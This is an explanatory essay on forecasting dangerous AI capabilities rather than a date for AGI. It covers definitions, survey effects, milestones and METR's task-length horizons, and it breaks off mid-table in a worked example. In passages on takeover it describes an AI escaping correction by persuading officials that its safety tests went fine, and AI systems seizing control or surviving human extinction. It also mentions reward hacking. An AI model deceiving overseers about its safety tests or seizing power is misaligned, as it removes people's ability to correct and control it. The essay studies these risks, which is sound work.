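# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities instead of a date for AGI

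## Why a date for AGI does not say when AI becomes dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though there is no agreed definition. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called timelines. Forecasters produce them by surveying AI researchers, running prediction markets or tournaments, or building models that extrapolate the computing power going into AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a shift in these forecasts over five years, from the middle of the century towards the near term, with markets and computing-based models now centred on the 2030s.

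Many people follow AGI timelines because they worry about what AI could do and want to know how long there is to prepare. But arguments that AI is dangerous are usually about more specific systems, such as AI that can do AI research without people, or agents that could seize power and keep it. A date for AGI is also a date for the danger only if AGI and the dangerous system are the same or arrive close together. Some forecasters have responded by predicting when specific capabilities will arrive instead.

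### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wikipedia defines it as AI that would "match or surpass human capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, quoted both definitions in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 and treated them as similar.

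An AI could fairly easily meet one definition of AGI without meeting another. For example, an AI might outperform people at 60% of all paid work, measured by its value, but be unable to learn on the job, so that it fails at running a business for a year or finishing a long research project. It would meet OpenAI's definition, because 60% is most of the work, but not Wikipedia's, because it fails at a good deal of human thinking. Another AI might equal people at every kind of thinking but have no robots to control. It would meet Wikipedia's definition, but whether it met OpenAI's would depend on how much of the world's valuable work is physical and how you count it.

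People already disagree about whether existing systems count as AGI. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, noting that the model could not manage a profitable vending machine, among other things. Both knew the model well and were using the same definition, but Cotra thought people read phrases like "virtually all" in very different ways.

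Survey researchers have tried to use stricter definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses the same initials for "human-level machine intelligence", an easier standard that requires only beating the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

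These choices matter a lot when, for example, an AI on sale to the public does every job at a computer better than almost any professional but cannot operate robots and costs ten times a human wage.

| Definition | Work covered | Limit on cost | Is the test case AGI (or HLMI)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | None | Unclear; depends on the share of physical work |
| Wikipedia | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None | Yes |
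| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Five times human labour | No, too expensive |
| Grace and colleagues (HLMI) | Every task | Cheaper than human workers | No, too expensive and no physical work |

If the price fell to twice a human wage, the system would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI without gaining any ability. That rule may be sensible for predicting effects on employment, but it is odd for predicting the risk of a weapon or a coup, because a government might pay ten times the wage for either.

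### How forecasters state a date

AGI forecasters usually spread probability over many years and report a summary, most often the median, which is the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The median can differ a good deal from the mode, the single most likely year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the title for the forecast. The team later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone could consistently give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median after 2030, because delays can last for decades.

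Forecasts also come with conditions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute considers AGI to have arrived when more than half of its panel of experts and skilled forecasters agree that a system meets the definition.

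That panel's answers, from April and May 2026, take some care to read. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on AGI's existence before 2100. Supposing that it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is tempting to report this as even odds of AGI by 2050, but the 80% has to come in as well:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
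- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

Even odds therefore fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The multiplication is rough, since the inputs are medians across many people and no single person need hold all of them.)

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is at the other extreme. Its last prediction for the coming twelve months is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction includes no definition. Benaich grades the report's predictions every year, so someone will have to decide in the autumn of 2027 what this one meant.

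### The faulty argument

Put a timeline beside a warning about AGI and an argument more or less assembles itself:

1. AGI is likely by year Y.
2. AGI could overpower humanity.
3. Therefore danger is likely by year Y.

This argument works only if "AGI" refers to the same system in both premises. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was forecasting a commercial product that beats good professionals at nine-tenths of their desk work for at most five times their pay. Perhaps such a product could overpower humanity, but that claim needs its own argument, and the panel's date is not evidence for it. If "AGI" instead means a system far more capable than all of humanity, the claim that it could overpower people looks much stronger, but the panel did not forecast a date for such a system.

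The *referent gap* is this difference between the system whose arrival a forecast dates and the system a danger argument is about. (Even with the gap closed, "could overpower" does not get us to "danger is likely", and the premises still missing there need separate treatment.)

Few people state this argument outright. More often, a reader takes a year from one source and a risk from another. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of "smarter-than-human AI systems". Anyone who attaches that figure to a survey's date for AGI may be combining claims about two different systems. This mistake is easier to make when forecasts of different things name the same year. In the autumn of 2026, Benaich predicted AGI for 2027 without defining it, Lifland and colleagues forecast automated AI researchers for 2027,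 and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts about high-level machine intelligence and then about superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence, and put the chance that this development would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. That estimate applies to superintelligence, so someone who attached it to the date for high-level machine intelligence could be off by decades.

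If AI that can do AI research produces superintelligence within a year, the gap between them may be too short to matter, and a date for one is roughly a date for the other. This could well happen, but it is a separate and contested forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records disagreement among experts over whether automating research would dramatically speed up AI progress in the coming decade. Even if the gap is short, AI could become dangerous before AGI, since a system that cannot run a shop or wire a house might still be very good at the one thing that makes it dangerous.

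### How much the wording moves the date

Even with a careful definition, the date can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The best-known evidence is a survey that Grace and colleagues ran in autumn 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The dates they gave are too old to be a guide to current opinion, but the survey's findings about wording still matter.

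The researchers put the question of human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, when machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both wordings told respondents to think about what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, one would expect similar answers, or slightly earlier ones for occupations. The combined forecasts were these:

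| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 |

That is a difference of 69 years at the median. The 2016 round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports, found a similar gap. Its 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away and HLMI 45 years away, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

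Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or thought about adoption despite the instructions. Alexander suspects that most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot, so small cues had large effects. It is hard to choose between these explanations, and more than one may be true.

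In the same survey, forecasts for the same event, HLMI, also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and half gave the probability that it would exist by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. The published 2047 combines the two with equal weights, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that turning such answers into one curve takes several further judgement calls.

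Experienced forecasters also gave very different answers for different definitions of advanced AI. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* analyses a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters (people with a strong record on shorter-range questions) gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI". This meant one system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a particular Atari game quickly. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters from the tournament gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or changes the world as profoundly. They gave a 3.8% chance by the same year of "transformative AI", defined as AI that makes world output grow by more than 15% in a year.

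Most of that spread is probably legitimate, because passing four tests is a lower bar than replacing all labour and should get an earlier date. But some of it is inconsistency. The tournament's experts gave a median 16% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and in the same follow-up survey they gave a 10% chance of the same jump in growth by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. A sharper definition helps when two people have different systems in mind, but it helps much less when a person has no stable opinion about either system.

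Later surveys have not removed the difficulty. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 round of the same survey, with "sooner than we thought" in its title. Katja Grace, who leads these surveys, advises readers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel had one of the most exact definitions so far, but a footnote to the announcement describes the AGI question as the year when AI beats "top human performance" on most non-physical work. That standard is higher than the 90th percentile and leaves out the limit on cost.

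### What the danger arguments are about

Three arguments for danger matter most in what follows, and each needs a different system.

One danger is that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up the research further. "Decades of progress could happen in years", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this acceleration has begun and that, if it compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The AI has to be good at AI research, but it could be useless at surgery and plumbing, and so fall well short of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

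Another danger is takeover, in which capable AI agents pursue goals that people did not intend and gain control that people cannot win back. Such agents must be skilled at tasks and also act on aims of their own over long periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defines AGI in a way that stresses measurable task performance and leaves out autonomous pursuit of goals. That is reasonable for a forecaster who wants something to measure, but the takeover argument depends on autonomous pursuit of goals. Takeover may also not require AI that can do every human job. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take control and keep it while still depending on people for key physical work.

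The last is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, as when a ruler uses it to control a population or a small group uses it to build a weapon. This may require only expert skill in a single field, with no autonomy. A system with that skill could arrive years before anything a survey would count as AGI, even if the AGI forecasts are correct.

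## The case for dating specific capabilities, and what a good milestone needs

Someone who accepts that a date for AGI is not a date for danger can respond by forecasting something else. Forecasters who take this route pick a *milestone*, a stated capability or event, and predict when it will arrive. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Arguments that AI is dangerous rest on particular capabilities, which people can name.
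2. People can define these capabilities well enough that observers would agree on when they had arrived.
3. Dating these capabilities loses nothing important that a date for AGI would have provided.
4. So forecasters should date these capabilities instead of AGI.

The conclusion more or less follows, so the argument is about as good as its premises. Each of them faces a serious objection.

### Naming the dangerous capabilities

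For some dangers, the capability to forecast is obvious. If you fear that a small group will use AI to build a biological weapon, you can ask when AI will be able to guide untrained people through making one. But the harm a capability does also depends on what the AI is trying to do, who controls it and how well everyone else can defend themselves. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI and sceptics looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The questions that mattered most to the worried group tended to be about whether AI pursues the goals people intend (alignment), which capability forecasts don't cover.

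One reply is that a capability only has to be necessary for the danger. If a takeover requires AI that can carry out plans lasting months, then a takeover can't happen before AI can do that, whatever else has to go wrong. Forecasting this earliest date helps people judge how long they have to prepare.

This is a good reply, but it covers only one route to disaster at a time. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes a hypothetical world where AI is weak at everything except persuasion. Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risks seriously, and by the time stronger AI arrives, it is too late to prepare. Anyone forecasting autonomous agents would have been watching the wrong capability. A list of dangerous capabilities gives an earliest date for danger only if the list is complete, and it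 is hard to see how anyone could check that.

### Agreeing that they have arrived

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a discouraging cycle in the history of AI tests. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a machine passes it, and people decide that the test never required intelligence. When computers learned to play chess, people said chess was only a matter of searching through moves. When language models started passing the Turing test, people said they were only parroting.

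But nobody disputes that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, only what the win meant. Observers can agree that a sharply defined event has happened, so the premise still holds.

Observers can easily agree on whether a machine has won at chess because it is a closed game with fixed rules and a clear result. For the same reason, a machine can win without the abilities that people use elsewhere, so the milestone turned out to mean little. A looser test can fail in another way. In 1984, a program called Racter met an apparent milestone for creativity, "a computer writes a published book", with a short collection of odd, rambling prose that was published mostly because a program had written it. Choosing milestones that observers would agree on can therefore mean choosing ones with little connection to the danger.

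### What a date for AGI still offers

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the best defence of AGI as a forecasting target in *Broad Timelines* (2026), although he thinks the target is getting less useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers who see the cloud from the valley can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside it, even if they later disagree about exactly where it began. A vague concept can be good enough while AGI is far away, but Ord thinks the world is now close enough for the vagueness to matter.

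A single date for AGI can replace separate forecasts for each important capability only if they all arrive at about the same time, and they may not. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, Ord lists the assumption that capabilities arrive together among fourteen common mistakes. AI improved quickly at mathematics and coding partly because a computer can check the answers, so a model can practise many times and learn from what worked. To learn to run a café in the same way, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. If progress stays this uneven, AGI will not arrive until the slowest important ability does, but one of the faster abilities may be enough to create the danger.

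That is a strong reason to forecast capabilities separately, but it doesn't fully support the claim that nothing important is lost. Someone deciding whether to start a five-year project wants one deadline. Given twenty dates for twenty capabilities, that person would have to make a further forecast to work out which date is the deadline.

### Relevance and testability

A useful milestone must be *relevant* to a danger and *testable*. It is relevant if learning whether AI has reached it would change a well-informed person's estimate of the danger, early enough to do something about that danger. It is testable if people who disagree about the danger would still agree, from the evidence available at the time, on whether AI had reached it.

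Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions, which they attribute mainly to time. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act. Questions that resolve next year allow forecasters to be scored and to learn from their mistakes, but their connection to a catastrophe in 2060 is debatable. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* lists the same problem among the obstacles to using good forecasting methods in practice, since decision-makers often cannot tell how a rigorous question bears on their choices.

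Many dangerous AI capabilities are also unsafe to test directly. A direct test of whether an AI could take over the world, for example, would require letting it try. Evaluators have to use a safe substitute, such as tasks in a sealed computer environment. A substitute can be easier than the real task, because it has no adaptive opponents or consequences that unfold over months. It can also be harder, if it forbids shortcuts that would work in the real world.

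Researchers have tried to measure relevance. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each which events would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or did not happen. The researchers compared a subset of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

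Their measure, the value of information, is the amount a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Suppose you put the chance of extinction at 1%. An event that would raise it to 10% but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening has little value, because you will almost certainly learn next to nothing. A coin-flip event that would move you to 1.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it did not has much more. McCaslin and colleagues express the result as a percentage of the maximum, which is what you would learn from being told the answer about extinction itself. Some of their averages were:

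| Question | Origin | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of things such as voting, bank accounts or free movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Deep learning revenue | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | Platform | 0.14% |

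Human–machine parity is the closest item on the list to AGI, and these forecasters expected to learn almost nothing from it. They expected to learn about ten times as much from the question about pathogens, a specific dangerous capability. This supports forecasting specific capabilities instead of AGI. But the two most informative questions were about harm that AI has already done. The measure doesn't account for whether people learn something in time to prepare, and it would be late to start preparing after AI had caused large-scale deaths.

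Which questions are most informative also depends on the forecaster. The superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. Most questions had eight forecasters, and the superforecasters were fairly sceptical of AI risk to begin with, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Even the direction of an update can be unclear. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems deprived many people of rights by 2030 as if they did not. A reader, Will Aldred, was surprised, because such an event might frighten governments into acting and so lower the risk. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only four to six experts had forecast each of these questions, and that in the earlier project with the sceptics, the worried group did expect escalating disasters to lower the risk.

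Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio of questions, some easy to resolve and others plainly relevant, because they do not think any single question can avoid the trade-off. They also recommend clusters of early-warning signs, each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to each other. Experts in 2015 nominated three such signs for a scenario in which AI disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. For questions that nobody can resolve for decades, Karger and colleagues propose splitting skilled forecasters into teams and scoring each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer. This gives feedback within days, but both teams can score well while making the same mistake.

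### Economic growth and the point of no return

Economic growth is at one end of the trade-off. Statisticians already measure it, and forecasters have often defined advanced AI by how much it would affect growth. Cotra once described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow *takeoff* (the period between automated research and AI far beyond human ability) as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

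In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a companion essay from December 2020, Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and loss of control, but the two might require different capabilities and would follow after different delays, so there is no reason to expect them together. To transform an economy, companies need AI that is cheaper than workers, and then they have to design products and build factories. Quietly steering a political faction might take only a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run. An AI that wanted to escape correction might only have to persuade the right officials that its safety tests had gone fine.

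The essay's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up until around 1850. People on the losing side who waited for growth to accelerate before reacting would have been 150 years too late. Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is loose, and that growth might instead speed up before control is lost. But if either could come years before the other, growth is still a poor warning sign.

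Kokotajlo would rather date the *point of no return*, when the people working to reduce AI risk can no longer do much about it. This could come years before AI controls anything. For example, a company might have a superhuman agent safely contained but no idea how to align it, while competitors are months from building their own and will not listen to warnings. Or many weaker systems might be making so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible.

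The point of no return is the most relevant milestone for anyone planning to reduce the risk, because it is their deadline, but it is very hard to test. Its date depends on who is trying to prevent the disaster and what they have to work with. Kokotajlo's definition specifies a group, but its members could disagree for years about whether they still had a chance. People who think the risk is small would deny that there was a point to pass. Kokotajlo also grants that influence may decline gradually, perhaps over years, and that this may already have begun. He thinks it is better to struggle to make the right concept precise than to settle for a precise concept of the wrong thing. That is reasonable advice for planning, but observers would still not know what to look for.

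### AI that does science or seeks power

Other proposals fall between these extremes because they describe a kind of system. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, coined the term PASTA, or "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such AI could produce dangerous technologies, including better AI, faster than people could adapt to them.

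Using PASTA as the milestone also avoids the common mistake of expecting mass unemployment to give warning before AI becomes dangerous. In Cold Takes' *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI*, Karnofsky argues that AI able to threaten humanity could come soon after AI that causes lasting unemployment, or even before it. If AI replaced America's roughly three million truck drivers, most of them would find other jobs, as workers have through centuries of automation. AI would have to be extraordinarily versatile to leave people with nothing else to do, and automating science might well be easier.

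PASTA is hard to test for because its definition requires AI to automate "all" the human work needed to speed up research. Suppose AI designs every experiment in a drug company and interprets every result, but people still feed the mice. Research would be much faster, though perhaps not as fast as if robots fed them, and observers would disagree about whether PASTA had arrived. Narrowing the target to AI research avoids most physical tasks of this kind, because most AI research happens on computers. This is one reason why forecasters now predict when an *Automated Coder* or a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will arrive instead.

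The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines *APS systems* by their advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans towards objectives, and it understands the world well enough to predict how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. Definitions of AGI based on task performance tend to leave out planning and strategic awareness. Including them makes APS unusually relevant to takeover, though much less relevant to misuse.

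Observers could argue about any of the three conditions. In 2026 an AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Ord was impressed, but he said in Wiblin's interview that mathematics also involves choosing interesting questions and inventing new concepts. People who agree on every fact about the proof could still disagree about whether the AI outperformed the best humans at a kind of research, and so about whether it showed advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. Planning and strategic awareness also come in degrees. For example, a model might write a good analysis of how a coup works but never use that knowledge in its own plans.

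### AI that could survive without people

Cotra tries to avoid the term "AGI". In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she suggested instead dating the arrival of a *self-sufficient AI population*. This would consist of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, and it could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To get there, AIs would have to maintain the power grid and repair the buildings that house their chips. They might grow for a while by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new places to put them. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for whatever ran out and survive events like geomagnetic storms, which would mean discovering new science. Cotra says AI clearly could not do this at the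 time, but thinks it might within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She expects that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, our "silicon descendants" could probably continue for centuries.

Whether an AI population is self-sufficient depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run every power station, but the population would not be self-sufficient if people never connected it to enough robots. Cotra counts this dependence as an advantage, though a milestone defined by abilities alone may seem better because it keeps business decisions out of the forecast. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist, and thinks that strong disagreement on this point is worth discussing.

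AIs would need to be self-sufficient to exterminate people and carry on, because if they killed everyone before they could maintain their own hardware, they would soon shut down too. But self-sufficiency is not necessary for a takeover in which AIs keep relying on people for physical work, and Cotra warns against waiting for it before taking precautions. Kokotajlo also mentions AIs that might not mind being destroyed along with us, for instance because they want to minimise something and expect to be replaced by systems that do not share that goal. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 2036 as the earliest date for takeover, even if Cotra's forecast turned out to be exactly right.

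She considered a more direct target, whether AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, but found it more confusing because people disagree about what counts as takeover. She prefers to assess near-term risk by asking what steps towards self-sufficiency an AI attempting a takeover would have to take, and watching for those steps.

Observers would have to infer whether the definition had been met from how much work people were still doing, since nobody is going to test it by removing everyone. Cotra concedes in a footnote that there will probably be an ambiguous period, when AIs do most of the research, robots are everywhere and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. Suppose that machines run every chip factory, but forty technicians still repair one kind of lens, and there are enough spare lenses for three years. Whether the AI population is self-sufficient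 then depends on whether AIs could learn the repair in three years without a teacher, and even the technicians might not know that. An ambiguous period of six months would hardly affect a forecast for the 2030s, but one of ten years would leave the date not much more precise than a date for AGI.

| Milestone | Relevance | Testability |
|---|---|---|
| Faster world economic growth | Weak, since it may come years after control is lost | High, using ordinary statistics |
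| Point of no return | Direct, since it is the deadline | Very low, and relative to who is trying to help |
| PASTA | High for runaway technology, less direct for takeover | Moderate, with disputes over the last human tasks |
| APS systems | High for takeover, low for misuse | Low to moderate, since all three conditions come in degrees |
| Self-sufficient AI population | High for extinction, but possibly late for takeover | Clear before and after, unclear in between |

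### The exchange over *Broad Timelines*

Ord ran into the same problem when he tried to replace AGI with a better milestone. His essay forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive and explains the term with examples: AI that could take over if it were misaligned, that has left 50% of people permanently unemployable, or that has made technology advance twice as fast worldwide. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it.

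A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Ord's examples differ widely and that each is vague in a way that "compounds rather than resolves" the trouble with AGI. The reader did not know how to decide when AI "could take over", and expected people to argue about it for years, as they have about AGI. The reader also found it unclear how someone permanently unemployable differs from someone unemployed, and said Ord should look for milestones that are actually measurable and uncontroversial if he wanted them to be.

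Ord agreed that his examples were vague and could happen at different times, but said his goal was to learn by when people need to have solved alignment or paused AI development, not to find a measurable and uncontroversial milestone. He knew of no precise definition that would give him that deadline. He could have asked when AI will be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, but he would then need another forecast to connect that date to the deadline. He would also have to worry about the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with people for legal or personal reasons unrelated to danger.

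The vagueness matters more the further apart the examples could be, and readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how far that was. One expected AI capable of takeover to come years after AI that doubled technological progress or made 50% of people unemployable. Another replied that by the time AI had done both, a huge number of AIs would probably be working on AI research, with the conceptual part of that work going perhaps a hundred times faster. Ten years' worth of human ideas would then take about five weeks, and that reader thought ten years' worth would be enough to get from top-human-level AI to wildly superhuman AI. The first reader became less sure and changed "expect" to "find it plausible". Someone else asked which people the 50% referred to, given that about a quarter of the world's workers were in farming in 2019.

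Ord is right that a crisp milestone needs a further forecast to connect it to the deadline, but people using a vague milestone have to make much the same forecast without noticing. In Wiblin's interview, Ord puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than a hundred. Someone who expects AI to double the pace of science in 2031 and to become capable of takeover in 2045 cannot tell whether to call Ord's median early or late. With a crisp milestone, they could at least find out whether they disagree with Ord about how fast AI is improving or about what makes it dangerous.

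The most closely measured milestone now in use is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. In the same interview, Ord warns that even if the trend in time horizons continues perfectly, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI.

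## Task-length horizons: how they are defined and measured

In the 2023 essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed the term *t-AGI*, where t is a length of time. Given that long for each task, most human experts would do worse than a t-AGI on most cognitive tasks. A one-second AGI might recognise what is in a photograph, a one-minute AGI might answer questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI could take on projects that take an expert a month. Forecasters can then ask when AI will advance from one-hour to one-day tasks without first agreeing on which level counts as AGI.

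Task length is a plausible stand-in for difficulty, because a worker on a longer project has more chances to make mistakes and more need to notice and recover from them. But Ngo's definition would be very hard to test. People could argue over what counts as "most cognitive tasks", just as they argue over definitions of AGI, and testers would have to find and time experts in every field.

In March 2025, METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works, published a way to measure a narrower version of the idea. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent's *time horizon* as the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of comparing AI with people in this way.

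Their tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The bar is also lower than Ngo's, since the AI only has to reach a human standard on half its attempts, not beat most experts. An AI with a one-day horizon on these tasks would still be far from a one-day AGI if it could not, for example, negotiate a lease.

### Timing people

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections:

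- SWAA: 66 single steps of software work, which take people between 1 and 30 seconds
- HCAST: 97 varied software tasks, from one minute to 30 hours
- RE-Bench: 7 difficult machine-learning engineering tasks of eight hours each

One of the shortest tasks, which takes about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster without breaking any of its features.

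METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. METR had no human times for 21 tasks in HCAST, so its researchers estimated the lengths.

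People failed at the longer tasks about half the time, and leaving out those attempts can make the tasks seem shorter than they are. If someone gives up after ten hours, that suggests the task is longer than the successful times imply. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failures makes AI models' horizons 28–47% longer.

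The people METR timed were also new to each task. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI, and no other knowledge of the project. On the web page where it publishes its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

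### Running the agent and fitting the curve

METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, meaning a model and the software that lets it use tools. METR ran each agent about eight times per task for the original paper and now runs it six times. Some tasks produce a score instead of a pass or fail, and for these METR sets a threshold based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the agent passes if it matches the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring system without doing the task.

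The result is a success rate for every task, from which METR estimates how success falls as tasks get longer. It fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. Fitting the curve to each agent gives values for h and β. The 50% horizon is h, because when t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

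Because of the logarithm, equal ratios of task length lower the agent's chances equally, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten hours to twenty. This is a simplification. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let the data determine the relationship and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's straight line. An AI can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

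### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, meaning that its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. Each doubling then multiplies its odds of success by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The odds are even at two hours. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the odds are 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30 to 1, which is a 23% chance of success.

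The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1. It is ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, or about 24 minutes.

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
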